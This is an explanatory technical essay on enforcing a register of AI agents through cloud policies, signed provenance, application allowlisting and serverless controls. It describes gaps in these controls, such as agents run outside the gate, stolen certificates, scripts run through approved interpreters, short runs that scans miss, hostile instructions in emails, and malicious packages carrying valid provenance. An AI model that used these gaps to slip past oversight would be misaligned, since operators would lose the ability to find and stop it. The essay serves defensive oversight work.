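An account that leaves the organization is no longer subject to its SCPs. In a new service that AWS is releasing to a limited number of customers, a fixed SCP named `BlockOrgEscape` stops users from closing their accounts, among other actions. Other companies can write a similar rule to stop accounts from leaving. Accounts that employees open themselves were never in the organization, and an SCP cannot add them.

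People can tag some resources only after creating them. Google Cloud's *Manage tags for resources* gives the example of a managed instance group, which keeps several identical machines running. Google accepts tags on individual machines at creation, so a company using Google Cloud should apply the rule to those, much as a Kubernetes gate should check pods as well as Deployments.

Google lists virtual machines and projects, but not functions, among the resources that can have mandatory tags. A company that runs agents as functions might give each agent its own project and require a tag with the agent's record number on that project. Google also shows how to block a database service in every project that lacks an approved tag. The same method could block functions in unregistered projects if Google's rule supports functions. After someone removes a tag, the block can take up to seven minutes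 to apply, and an agent could still start during that time.

Tags can also change after a machine starts. Without a further rule, a developer could create a machine tagged with record 0417 and delete the tag an hour later. AWS gives an example rule that stops people from adding, changing or deleting tags on a machine that already has an approved one. Banning people from adding any tags would go too far, because they need that permission to create a machine with a tag. Azure's deny effect covers updates as well as creation, so a rule that requires a tag should also stop people from removing it.

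Azure also has a built-in policy that adds a missing tag with a default value. This is convenient for cost codes but harmful for record numbers, because an unregistered agent would receive a number that looks valid.

### Machines that predate the rule

As with pods, a new rule does not remove machines that are already running, so the company still has to establish the baseline. In an example from Google Cloud's *Organization policy constraints*, a new rule blocks one kind of remote access to virtual machines, but existing machines keep that access until someone updates their settings.

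Azure helps most directly with finding machines that predate a rule. It checks existing resources when a company assigns the rule and every 24 hours after that, and it marks those that break the rule. This gives the company a list of machines without record numbers, but it doesn't detect false numbers.

The example SCP would not stop an old, unrecorded machine from restarting without a tag, because AWS treats starting a stopped machine as a different action from creating one. The company can either replace its old machines with new ones or add a statement that denies `ec2:StartInstances` when the machine has no `agent-record` tag.

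AWS advises companies to test an SCP by moving accounts into a separate organizational unit a few at a time, because a mistake at the root could lock people out of important services. Each account then has its own baseline date, which comes only after the company has also registered or replaced the account's old machines.

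## Signed provenance as a condition of deployment

A pod or virtual machine can carry a record number and still start software that the record doesn't describe. The binding condition therefore requires the gate to compare the software with the record. The gate can compare hashes, but a hash doesn't show where software came from. A developer could build an agent on a laptop from code nobody else has read, then register its hash. Each release also has a new hash, so someone has to update the record every time.

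A provenance attestation can help with both problems. It is a signed statement of how someone built a piece of software and what sources they used.

### What an attestation contains

Many attestations use a format from in-toto, a framework for signed claims about the steps in producing software. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which gives the software's name and hash, a predicate, which holds the claim, and a field that identifies the type of claim. In a provenance attestation, the predicate lists the build system, source repository and build settings. *Sentry* (2025), a research design for authenticating models and datasets, wraps the statement in an envelope that carries the signature. Because the signature covers the hash, the gate detects any attempt to attach the invoice agent's attestation to a different image.

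Signing normally requires guarding a private key for years. Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools, avoids this by issuing a short-lived certificate that links a temporary key to an identity the signer already has, such as a build job's account. It also records each signature in a public log, where a company can check for unexpected signatures.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of industry guidelines that grades how far a company can trust provenance. At Build Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the provenance. At Build Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing its signing key.

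### Checking an attestation at the gate

SLSA's *Build* sets out how to verify provenance. For the invoice agent, a gate would take three steps.

1. It checks the signature against a list of build systems the company trusts.
2. It compares the hash in the attestation with the hash of the image about to start.
3. It compares the build system, source repository and build settings with the values the company expects for this agent, and refuses any setting it doesn't recognize.

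The expected values can go in the agent's record. Record 0417 might require an image that the company's own build system made from the invoice agent's repository. Next week's release would then pass without a change to the record, but last year's release would pass too, even if it had a known fault. A company that wants to know which version is running should also log the image's hash at each start.

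Lees and Chuvakin explain that in the version of Binary Authorization Google sells, the build system, the vulnerability scanner and the testers can each sign their own attestation. An attacker who compromises the scanner still has to satisfy the other checks.

The registration service could also sign an image to attest that it belongs to record 0417. The gate could then confirm registration even while the register is down. But the signature would remain valid after someone withdrew the record, so the gate would still need a way to detect withdrawals.

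### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google's internal system connects these checks to the credentials that a job needs. Some of the system's key concepts later went into SLSA. Google says code normally goes through four steps.

1. **Code review.** At least one engineer other than the author approves each change to the main code repository.
2. **Verifiable build.** An isolated build system, which the people requesting builds cannot alter, produces the program and signed provenance for it.
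3. **Container.** The build system's output goes into a container image, and a configuration file specifies the image, arguments and settings for the Borg job.
4. **Service identity.** The job runs under the identity of a service and receives cryptographic credentials to prove that identity to other services.

Each service has a policy specifying which code and configuration may run under its identity. By default, both must come from the reviewed repository, so a developer can't change a job's behaviour with an unreviewed command-line setting. This would matter for an agent whose instructions and tool list are in its configuration. Changing the policy also requires review.

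When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller, Borg Prime, checks with Binary Authorization whether the job meets the policy. Borg Prime also issues the certificates that jobs use as identification. A job that fails the check doesn't start or receive a certificate, even if the person who submitted it has permission to deploy jobs.

Google described this in 2019 as a move from trusting a job's identity to trusting specific code. Previously, trusting the payments service also meant trusting every employee who could run a job under its identity. With the new check, only code that meets the policy can use that identity to access data.

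### Why the certificate matters

Suppose an engineer starts an unrecorded agent directly on a machine, without going through Borg Prime. The agent runs, but it has no certificate, so the customer database refuses its requests. The company can therefore concentrate on protecting the one component that issues certificates, and an overlooked way of starting agents does less harm.

Requiring a certificate keeps unrecorded agents out of the database only if the database accepts no other credential. If it also accepts an employee's password, an agent with that password can get in. An agent might also steal a certificate from an approved job, or do harm without any internal credential, for example by posting on a public website. The operator would not know to stop such an agent, because it is not in the register.

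A service policy also doesn't record agents individually, because several jobs can run under one identity. Withdrawing that identity's access would affect all of them. A company that wants to stop agents individually could give each its own identity, or keep a separate list of the jobs that use each identity.

### Checking jobs after they start

A job can pass the check when it starts and later violate the policy because its owner has tightened the policy after finding a flaw. The job would fail the check if it started now, even though its code and certificate are unchanged. Google's daily check of running jobs can find such a job.

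Almost 24 hours could pass before the owners receive a notice, and the job then continues until someone acts. A company could shorten this delay by issuing certificates that last an hour and repeating the policy check at each renewal. The job would then lose access within an hour, even if nobody read the notice. But if the certificate service failed for more than an hour, every running job would lose access too.

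Rechecking also limits the effect of some exceptions. In rare cases, Google lets a service opt out of the check at deployment, but the later checks still apply. Google also allows some services weaker rules, which may require only that it can trace the code to its source.

Google doesn't say which controls replace human review for iterative machine-learning work and high-frequency data analysis. Agent developers may also make changes too often for a person to review each one, since someone might revise a prompt thirty times in an afternoon. Because Borg's policies apply to identities, the same code can run under a looser policy in testing and a stricter one in production. An agent team could likewise run unreviewed prompts under a test identity, provided each version still has a record.

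Other companies may find the whole system harder to introduce. Google says adoption was easier because most of its teams already shared one code repository, review process, build system and deployment system.

### Which parts of an agent a company can sign

Much of an agent consists of files that exist before it starts, and a company can sign those. Other parts change while it works.

| Part | Can the company sign it before the start? | What the signature leaves open |
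|---|---|---|
| Harness, in a container image | Yes | Code that the harness downloads later |
| Model weights on the company's machines | Yes | Whether the machine loads the same file |
| Model hosted by a vendor | No, because the company doesn't have the weights | The company relies on the vendor to report changes |
| System prompt and tool definitions | Yes | Changes to the service behind a tool |
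| Memory | Only its initial contents | Everything the agent adds |
| Retrieved text and conversation | No | Instructions hidden in an email or web page |

Signing only some of the fixed parts leaves the system open to tampering. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examines systems whose owners sign the weights or container but not the templates that format prompts for the model. An attacker can then change the model's behaviour without invalidating a signature. According to the paper, its attack fails if the owner signs the whole bundle and verifies it when the model is used.

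A single signed bundle may not suit every agent. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a deployed system may combine several models, adapters (small sets of weights that modify a model) and prompt templates as it runs. The company could sign each component and a list of permitted combinations, and have the harness refuse any combination not on the list.

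For the parts that change, a company can sign a log of what happened. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes this for agents that write software. The harness logs each session's prompts, tool calls and results, and a signed statement links those logs to the code the agent produced. A later gate can refuse to deploy code that lacks this evidence. Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, do not report tests of the design in operation, and they note that a valid signature doesn't show that a log is true or complete. Because the gate checks the evidence after the agent has acted, it can keep bad code out of production but can't stop the agent from emailing a customer.

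### Model weights that arrive after the check

On Kubernetes, a gate can verify a pod's container image without verifying the model the pod will run. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) studies KServe, a widely used platform for running models. Typically, a helper container in the pod downloads the weights from storage after the API server has admitted the pod. The gate can therefore check at most the address of the weights, and someone could replace the file at that address.

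One remedy is to package the weights as a container image. The pod's description can then include the image's hash, which the gate can check before the pod starts. Packaging can also make later starts much faster. For files the size of a 70-billion-parameter model, starting another copy took 11.7 seconds when the machine already held the image, compared with 40.7 minutes to download the weights again. But the first download of an image took up to twice as long as an ordinary download.

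Kliukovkin proposes that the helper container verify weights kept in ordinary storage. Computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 percent. In July, the KServe community was still reviewing the proposal. Another container in the pod could still alter the files after the check. If only the model server restarts, it reuses the files without a new check.

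The weights may also differ from the ones their developer signed. People who run models on their own machines often use a quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Someone other than the developer usually makes the copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None recorded enough about how the publisher made the files for an outsider to reproduce them reliably. In a trial on four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor, but only after working out settings that the publishers had not disclosed.

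A signature on a quantized copy shows only who published it, and the copy may still differ from the original in ways it shouldn't. A company can avoid relying on the publisher by quantizing the original signed weights in its own build system and putting the copy's hash in the agent's record.

### Model signing in 2025 and 2026

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) develops a common way to sign models. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the foundation's first stable software for signing and verifying them. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) presented a separate specification, which lets developers build compatible tools in other programming languages.

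Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, another model-sharing site, has also worked with the group behind the specification on signing models at upload, according to an interview with the group's leader, Mihai Maruseac, in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (July 2026).

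Verification is less advanced. Maruseac describes a future in which frameworks that load and run models, such as PyTorch, reject any model whose signature fails verification. Until then, the user or the company's gate has to check the signature.

The group also plans to sign datasets and the instruction files that agents read, such as AGENTS.md. This should need few changes, because the software already treats a model as a collection of files. Storing many attestations about one model is harder. The group has considered a single file with one attestation per line, but someone could delete a line. A gate that requires specific attestations would detect the deletion of any of those, but not of a warning it didn't require.

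### Valid signatures on malicious software

Signed provenance can be accurate even when the software is malicious. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes provenance as strong evidence of what an artifact is and how it was made, but warns that it does not prove safety or human authority. Maruseac notes that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether the model is malicious, which makes the problem worse for models.

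Attackers exploited this several times in 2026. In May, they ran their own code in the release process of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript packages, and published 84 malicious package files. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the files carried valid attestations that named the correct repository and build process. A gate that checked for the expected builder would have admitted them.

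Some reports said these packages had met Build Level 3. The SLSA project says that attestations from npm, the registry that distributed the packages, reach only Level 2, and that the isolation required at Level 3 would have prevented this attack. The project has an interest in defending its own levels, but it gives a specific explanation, which is that one build was able to contaminate another and a build could reach the signing credentials.

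Isolation would not help if the attacker changed the source code itself. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that in June attackers used a Red Hat employee's account to bypass code review and publish at least 32 malicious packages with accurate provenance. The SC Media commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* describes an August attack that began with one developer's account and spread to more than 1,280 packages.

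In September, attackers targeted a package that gives agents access to tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* quotes the security company CloudSEK: "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The malicious code ran when someone launched the tool server, so a company could have installed the package without immediate harm, then launched it after a pre-launch check confirmed that its provenance was valid.

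These attacks need different remedies. Rebuilding a package on independent machines can expose a contaminated build, because the result differs from the published file, but it doesn't detect malicious source code, which the rebuild also includes. For malicious source code, a gate can require evidence that someone reviewed each change. SLSA's newer Source Track provides a way to record that evidence. Google's default policy has a similar requirement for the company's own code, but Google says it often lacks the same review controls over changes by outside developers.

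A company can also keep its own copies of outside packages and wait a few days before using a new release. The malicious version in September was the latest release for less than 36 minutes, so even a one-day delay would probably have avoided it. But urgent security fixes would also arrive late unless someone reviewed and approved them sooner.

The company's gates need the same precautions. GitLab's *Pipeline security lessons from March supply chain incidents* (2026) reports that attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, software that passes requests from applications to AI models, using credentials they had stolen through a compromised security scanner. A company could use LiteLLM as a gateway to control its agents, so a malicious version might expose the credentials of every agent that connects through it.

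If a malicious package gets into a registered agent, the operator can still find the agent in the register and stop it. Maruseac describes using GUAC, another OpenSSF project, to trace every model trained on a particular dataset. A company could use provenance in the same way to help find which of its 500 agents contain the package. But SLSA does not require provenance to list every dependency, so an agent missing from the results may still contain the package. If the package can move money or steal credentials, the operator may have to stop all 500 agents and restart each one only after checking it.

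## Application allowlisting and programs that run other programs

Companies usually check provenance where they deploy software centrally. But on a laptop or an ordinary server, anyone with an account can start a program by typing its name, so the operating system has to do the check. With application allowlisting, the operating system refuses to run any program that is not on a list. NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) contrasts this with antivirus software, which blocks programs known to be bad and permits everything else.

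An allowlist is in effect a register of programs, so its usefulness for agents depends on how much of an agent is a program.

### Identifying a program by hash, signer or path

| The list identifies a program by | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Path, meaning the folder it is in | One entry covers many programs and their updates | Anyone who can write to the folder can add a program |
| Publisher's signature | The list changes only when a publisher or its key does | It admits the publisher's other products, and old versions with known faults |
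| Hash | It identifies one exact file, whatever its name or location | Every update needs a new entry, and someone has to remove the old one |

Sedgewick and colleagues consider combining signatures with hashes the most accurate way to identify programs, but warn that this can be hard to maintain. Many products therefore let an administrator name trusted updaters, and automatically add the files those updaters write to the list. An agent should never run under a trusted updater's account, because any program it wrote would be approved automatically.

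A company can build its first list by scanning a machine. The guide requires a clean machine that no one has used, because scanning any other could put malware on the list. An analyst's unrecorded agent could get onto the list in the same way.

Australia's government recommends allowlisting, which it calls application control, as one of its Essential Eight security measures. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) helps organizations choose how strictly to apply these measures. According to Microsoft's *Essential Eight application control*, level 1 requires application control on workstations, level 2 adds servers that face the internet, and level 3 adds the other servers. A company at level 2 could therefore meet its target with no application control on the internal server where its invoice agent runs.

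ASD also lists measures that do not count as application control, including a portal from which staff can install approved applications. A catalogue of approved agents likewise does not control which agents run if nothing blocks the unlisted ones.

### App Control on Windows and fapolicyd on Linux

Microsoft's current system is App Control for Business, formerly Windows Defender Application Control. Its policies apply to every user of a machine and can identify programs by hash, publisher or path. AppLocker, its predecessor, now receives only security fixes.

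For Linux, ASD suggests fapolicyd, a background service that keeps a database of trusted files. According to the project's own description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *File Access Policy Daemon*, a program that tries to open or execute a file has to wait for fapolicyd's decision. On systems that use the RPM package format, the installer adds new software to the database.

Debian's *FAPOLICYD.RULES* defines a rule as a decision, a permission, the program requesting access, and the file requested. The service reads the rules from the top and applies the first one that matches.

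### Why an approved interpreter weakens the list

An interpreter, such as Python or PowerShell, is a program that carries out instructions from a file or from someone at a keyboard. When a developer runs a Python script, the operating system starts Python, which then reads the script. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, which describes another allowlisting system, explains that such scripts are "merely text files that are read". A check on what the machine executes therefore covers the interpreter but not the script.

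Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)* states that if a policy allows an interpreter that does not consult App Control, it implicitly allows every script the interpreter runs. Microsoft says many third-party Java and Python engines do not consult App Control, and advises customers to ask the vendor.

In terms of the six conditions, the gate still refuses unlisted programs, but binding fails because the entry for Python doesn't describe what Python is doing. Removing Python would restore the binding, but that is impractical for a company whose agents are written in Python.

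### Remedies for scripts

Before PowerShell runs a script, it checks the script with App Control. According to Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell*, versions from 7.3 can get one of three results: run the script, block it, or run it in Constrained Language mode. This mode prevents scripts from creating most kinds of object or loading arbitrary code, and the same limits apply to commands that someone types. The configuration in ASD's *Windows Defender application control*, part of a blueprint for government systems, turns the feature on.

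Restricting a script limits the damage it can do, but the script still runs, and a register must stop unregistered agents from starting at all. Microsoft also warns that App Control logs an unapproved script as "blocked" even though the interpreter may go on to run it. An operator could read that entry and wrongly conclude that an unregistered agent never started.

Script signing extends publisher rules to scripts. In *Implement Application Whitelisting of Scripts*, the Center for Internet Security asks organizations to allow only authorized, digitally signed scripts, including Python files. But a signature has no effect unless something checks it before the script runs, and on Windows that check again depends on the interpreter.

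Because fapolicyd acts when a program opens a file, it can check scripts without the interpreter's help. Its default rules let programs open Python files, and files in about twenty other languages and formats, only if the files are in the trusted database. This works only if fapolicyd recognizes the file as code.

Linux has also gained a way for interpreters to cooperate, a flag called `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`, which the Linux kernel documentation describes in *Executability check*.

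1. The interpreter opens the script.
2. It passes the open file to the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the flag set.
3. The kernel applies the rules it would apply to a program and reports whether it would allow the file to execute. It doesn't start anything.
4. The interpreter runs the script or refuses it, depending on two settings.

Under the first setting, `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE`, the interpreter should run only files that pass the check. Under the second, `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE`, it should refuse commands typed by a user or passed as text by another program. Both are off by default. A service manager or container runtime can turn them on for a process and lock them. The documentation recommends both for system services that should run only trusted scripts.

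The kernel does not enforce the fourth step, so the remedy works only with interpreters that implement it. The kernel's own part has been complete since Linux 6.14. Linus Torvalds merged the flag on 23 January 2025, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*. *ipe: add script enforcement mechanism* (Huang, 2025) then proposed connecting the flag to IPE, which previously could check an interpreter but not its scripts. The Linux kernel documentation included the change by version 6.19.

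Other software is slowly adding support for the flag. In June 2026, Nagy (2026) noted on a developers' mailing list that glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, now defines it. In *add execveat syscall wrapper*, posted to the same list, Soss (2026) proposed that musl, a smaller C library, add the function that uses the flag.

Python may take longer to add the check. In *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture) and Linux executability secure bits*, a thread on the Python forum, a developer asked for it and reported finding only a similar request for Perl. Someone replied that they doubted Python would adopt it, because doing so would imply a promise of complete security that the project has no staff to keep. They suggested that users build their own Python and add the check through audit hooks, which let outside code inspect what Python is about to do.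 The Linux kernel documentation for version 7.2 still warns that existing interpreters are not covered until someone adds the call. A company that wants to rely on the two settings should therefore test whether its build of Python applies them.

A script can also change between the check and the moment the interpreter reads it. The kernel prevents this when it executes a script directly, and *Add O_DENY_WRITE*, a proposal from August 2025, would let interpreters request the same protection. Debian's manual recommends the simpler precaution of limiting who can write to trusted files.

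### One Python binary and three agents

Even if a company controls every script, it may have approved only the harness. Suppose a server has one approved copy of Python and one approved harness, and three agents use both. The agents have the same tools and differ only in the text file that holds each one's instructions.

- The invoice agent chases unpaid invoices.
- The supplier agent answers suppliers' questions about payments.
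- The office assistant does whatever the next ticket in a queue asks.

In a month of 20 working days, the company updates Python once and revises each agent's instructions five times. Each agent handles 40 tasks a day. The company has to decide what a record should identify.

| The record identifies | New records in the month | What the operator can single out and stop | What the record leaves open |
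|---|---|---|---|
| The Python binary | 1 | All Python programs on the server | Which agents exist |
| The configuration: harness, instructions, tools and model | 15 | One agent | What the office assistant is doing today |
| The task | 2,400 | One task | The steps the model chooses during the task |

A record of the binary is easy to keep but contains very little information about the agents. Someone can create a fourth agent by writing another text file, and the allowlist will still be correct. This is worse than the process that hosts 200 agents, where the operator at least knows which process to end. Here, ending every Python process would also stop any payroll script on the server.

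A record of the configuration works well for the invoice and supplier agents, whose instructions describe their jobs. It works less well for the office assistant, which may get a ticket to summarize a contract at ten o'clock and another to refund a customer at eleven. Its configuration hash is the same for both jobs, and its stated purpose is only to handle tickets.

Task records would show the refund, but nobody could review 2,400 of them a month. The company could register configurations and have the ticket system log each task under the agent's record before assigning it. An operator could then search the log to find and stop every agent that is issuing refunds.

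Each agent should also run under its own operating-system account. The operator can then stop one agent by ending all the processes under its account, and ordinary file permissions can keep each agent from reading another's instructions.

### Checking the text as well as the program

By default, fapolicyd does not check an agent's instructions. A security advisory from HPE Aruba Networking lists the file types that fapolicyd treats as languages, and the list does not include plain text or Markdown, a format developers often use for prompts. In the rule set in Oracle's *Managing Policies*, the last rule lets any program open any file that no earlier rule covers.

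A company could keep approved instructions in one folder and put two rules of its own ahead of that last one:

```
allow perm=open exe=/usr/bin/python3.9 : dir=/srv/agents/ trust=1
deny_audit perm=open exe=/usr/bin/python3.9 : dir=/srv/agents/
```

The first rule lets Python open a file in the folder if the file is in the trusted database. The second refuses any other file there and logs the attempt. The registration service would add a file to the database only after writing the file's record. Because fapolicyd can be set to compare only file sizes, the company should set it to compare hashes. The agent's logs and memory have to go in another folder, or the agent will be unable to reopen them. The project advises trying new rules in a monitoring mode first, since a mistake can lock up the whole system.

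The harness could use the kernel's `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` for the same purpose. The check ignores a file's format, so a harness could submit its instruction file as an interpreter submits a script, and stop if the kernel would not allow the file to execute. According to the documentation, interpreters should check every file that contains what they treat as executable code, which for a harness arguably includes the prompt.

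Like prompt signing, both methods check files that exist before the agent reads them. They do not cover text that arrives over the network.

### Instructions composed during the run

Emails, tool results and the model's own earlier output also affect what an agent does while it works. A list of exact texts can't include these in advance, and a list that allows any email also allows one with hostile instructions. Allowlisting has the same limit with ordinary software, since IPE cannot verify code that a program generates as it runs.

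Developers of ordinary programs can partly solve this problem. The 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference slides on the kernel check say that approved scripts must handle untrusted input safely, for example by never passing it to a function that would execute it. An invoice program can treat an email purely as data. An agent is useful because it acts on requests in the email, so its developers cannot separate data from instructions as cleanly.

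A company could try to forbid instructions written during the run. With both Linux settings on, a cooperating interpreter would refuse code that the model had just written and passed to it as text. That may suit the invoice agent, but it would make a coding agent useless. It also would not affect instructions in ordinary language, which the harness sends to the model without using an interpreter.

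So even a complete register can't limit what an approved agent will do. The usual response is to control the agent's credentials and tool calls instead. An agent can write endlessly many instructions, but it may need only a dozen tools, which a company can list. Microsoft's App Control handles batch files, which are lists of Windows commands, in a similar way. It doesn't directly control the batch file, but it checks any program the file tries to start. Likewise, controls on tool calls would leave the office assistant's text unchecked but block the refund if the assistant had no permission to issue one.

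The reply fails if an approved tool is itself an interpreter. An operator learns as little about an agent from a tool list that includes "run Python code" as from an allowlist that includes Python. The kernel documentation exempts JavaScript engines in web browsers from the check because a sandbox should already keep them from harming the user's environment. A company could likewise let a coding agent run whatever it writes inside a sandbox that holds no credentials, and make the tools that reach outside it narrow. An operator can understand and withdraw an entry such as "refund up to £50 on an existing order", whereas "run a database command" could mean almost anything.

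## Serverless functions and other short-lived workloads

An allowlist can check programs only on machines where the company can install it. With serverless computing, a company uploads code to a cloud provider, which runs it on machines the company can't access. In 2025, 65 percent of the AWS customers of Datadog, a monitoring company, used Lambda, Amazon's serverless service, according to Datadog's *State of Containers and Serverless*. A Lambda function may run for less than a minute at a time, so a search for running agents can easily miss it.

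### One function and its many runs

Suppose the invoice agent's harness is a Lambda function. A developer uploads the code once and connects it to an event, such as an overdue invoice arriving in a storage folder. AWS's *Running code with Lambda* explains that Lambda passes each event to the code, which runs in an isolated execution environment with its own memory and temporary disk. If 50 invoices arrive together, Lambda creates more environments, and it stops them when demand falls.

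| | How long it lasts | What starts it | In AWS's audit log by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function: the stored code and its settings | Until someone deletes it | A developer or deployment tool | Yes |
| Invocation: one run of the code | Until it finishes or reaches its time limit | An event or a direct call | No |
| Execution environment: the space in which runs take place | Usually a few hours at most | Lambda | No |

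After a run, Lambda freezes the environment and may reuse it for the next event. AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle* warns that if Lambda reuses the environment, any background process that the earlier run left unfinished resumes. An email the agent was preparing for one customer could therefore go out during a run about another.

The audit log, CloudTrail, shows who created, changed or deleted each function. According to AWS, it records invocations only if the company turns on an option that costs extra. Customers could not log invocations in CloudTrail before AWS introduced that option (AWS, 2017). Prowler's *Lambda function Invoke API calls are recorded by CloudTrail*, a check in a security-audit tool, rates a missing invocation log as low severity. That seems reasonable if a company only needs to know which functions exist, but less so if it is investigating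 which run paid the wrong supplier.

CloudTrail also omits a function's code and its environment variables, which are settings the code can read when it runs. If one of those variables contains the agent's instructions, the log shows that someone changed the settings but not what the new instructions are. The registration service therefore has to keep its own hash of the code and settings.

### The chance that a scan sees a short run

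A discovery tool that scans for running workloads at fixed intervals can miss a short one. If a run lasts D seconds and scans happen every T seconds, with D less than T, the tool detects the run only if a scan happens within D seconds of the run's start. If the run is equally likely to start at any moment between two scans, the chance of detection is D/T.

For a run of 40 seconds, the chance depends on the interval as follows.

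| Time between scans | Chance of seeing the run | Runs seen out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 67% | 6,667 |
| 5 minutes | 13% | 1,333 |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 111 |
| 24 hours | 0.05% | 5 |

The first interval is Gatekeeper's default for audits, and the last is how often Azure rechecks existing resources against a policy. A tool would have to scan at least every 40 seconds, or 2,160 times a day, to detect every 40-second run.

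Another calculation gives the same result for hourly scans. AWS's *Configuring reserved concurrency for an Event Function* estimates the number of runs in progress by multiplying the average number of requests per second by their average duration in seconds. At 10,000 runs a day, this gives about 4.6 runs in progress, so 24 scans would detect about 111 runs in total.

The formula fails if the timing isn't random. If a timer starts a function at ten past every hour, a scan that runs on the hour will never see it. If the timing is random, a scan is fairly likely to catch an agent eventually if the agent runs repeatedly. After 100 runs of 40 seconds, the chance that an hourly scan has seen at least one is about 67 percent. An agent that runs only once is much harder to find.

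These odds apply to a search for running workloads. A function stays in the account between runs, so a scan that lists functions will find it even when it is idle. Such a scan misses a function only if someone creates and deletes it between scans, or if the scan doesn't cover the function's account and region.

### How long containers and functions live

Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* found that 60 percent of containers lasted one minute or less and 74 percent lasted five minutes or less. The security company drew on data from millions of cloud accounts and containers that its customers run. Most of these containers stopped because they had finished a brief task, and only a fraction because of errors.

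Datadog's figures are lower. Almost two-thirds of the Kubernetes containers it measured in 2025 ran for less than ten minutes, and about one-third for less than one minute. Datadog collected data over two days and excluded containers that were still reporting in the final hour. This removed many long-lived containers, so the share of short-lived ones among all containers is probably smaller still. Datadog also excluded containers that only prepare a pod before the main program starts. If Sysdig counted those, that could explain part of the difference.

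Both surveys count each container once, however long it runs, so their figures can look very different from a snapshot of a cluster. If 600 containers run for 40 seconds each at random times during a day and 400 run all day, a snapshot will show the 400 and, on average, fewer than one of the 600. An operator looking at a dashboard of running containers could easily conclude that the company has hardly any short-lived ones.

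Datadog found that most short-lived containers came from Jobs, scheduled Jobs and directly created pods, while containers running longer than ten minutes usually belonged to longer-lasting objects such as Deployments. A gate that checks only Deployments would therefore miss many of the short-lived workloads that scans are also likely to miss.

There is less evidence about functions. Datadog (2020) reported that two-thirds of the time limits customers had set on Lambda functions were 60 seconds or less. A time limit only caps how long a run can last, and six-year-old figures are weak evidence about agents. AWS says functions on Lambda's ordinary machines can now run for 30 minutes, up from 15. In September, AWS (2026) raised the maximum to 90 minutes for some functions on Managed Instances, which are machines in the customer's own account. AWS lists running AI models among the uses for both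 changes, so agents' runs may well last longer than the typical run in 2020.

### Inventories built from audit events

A company can build its inventory from audit events instead of scans. Each creation or invocation then adds an entry, so even a 40-second run that a scan could miss is recorded. AWS says customers can forward invocation events for "near real-time processing". That phrase doesn't specify the delay, so the company should measure it by running a harmless function and timing how long it takes to appear in the inventory.

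Even with a very fast inventory, a person rarely has time to act on a short-lived workload. Sysdig says its customers receive an alert within five seconds on average, and that those using its investigation features take almost three and a half minutes to investigate. A 40-second run would end long before then. Sysdig sells these tools, so other companies may well be slower. For short-lived containers, Sysdig recommends admission controllers to decide what may run and automated responses that can pause or stop a container.

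Events can also arrive out of order. Suppose someone deletes a function and then creates another with the same name. If the deletion event arrives last and the inventory processes events in the order they arrive, it will remove the record of a function that still exists. The inventory should therefore sort events by the time they occurred.

Discovery vendors have begun to address short-lived agents. Help Net Security's *AppViewX targets shadow AI risks with agent discovery and runtime enforcement* reports that an AppViewX product can now find short-lived agents that run as scripts. The article repeats the vendor's claim and gives no detection rate.

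### Registering the function or each invocation

The company can refuse to create any function without a record number, as it does with virtual machines. This check happens before the first run, so it works equally well for runs of 40 seconds and 40 minutes. One record then covers all 10,000 runs a day. Registering every run separately would add 3.65 million records a year, and each run would have to wait for its record before starting.

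As with pods, the gate must also check changes, such as new code for a registered function. According to AWS, Lambda may run either the old or the new version for a brief period after an update, typically less than a minute. The old version's record must therefore stay open until that period ends and the old version's last run finishes.

AWS now lets a company package its own runtime, the software that runs a function's code, and update it centrally. Every function that uses the runtime picks up the update automatically, even though its own code hasn't changed, so a record that identifies only that code would no longer describe everything that runs. The company can avoid this by registering each runtime version and listing the functions that use it.

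An agent can also run on AWS without a function. AWS has added an agent step to Step Functions, its service for building workflows. The AWS scheduler can call many other AWS services directly. A rule that covers only functions would miss workflows and schedules, so the company should require a record number for those too.

### What happens when an operator disables a function

An operator can disable a function by setting its reserved concurrency, the number of runs allowed at once, to zero. AWS says this stops the function from processing any events until someone removes the limit. Its instructions do not cover runs already in progress, so the operator should assume that they continue until they finish or reach their time limit.

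This hardly matters if a run lasts 40 seconds, but an agent with a 90-minute limit that started one minute before the order could send emails for another 89 minutes. The operator should therefore block its account at the mail server as well. The company can reduce the problem by setting each function's time limit close to the time its work requires. If the record includes that limit, the operator also knows how long to wait before checking that everything has stopped.

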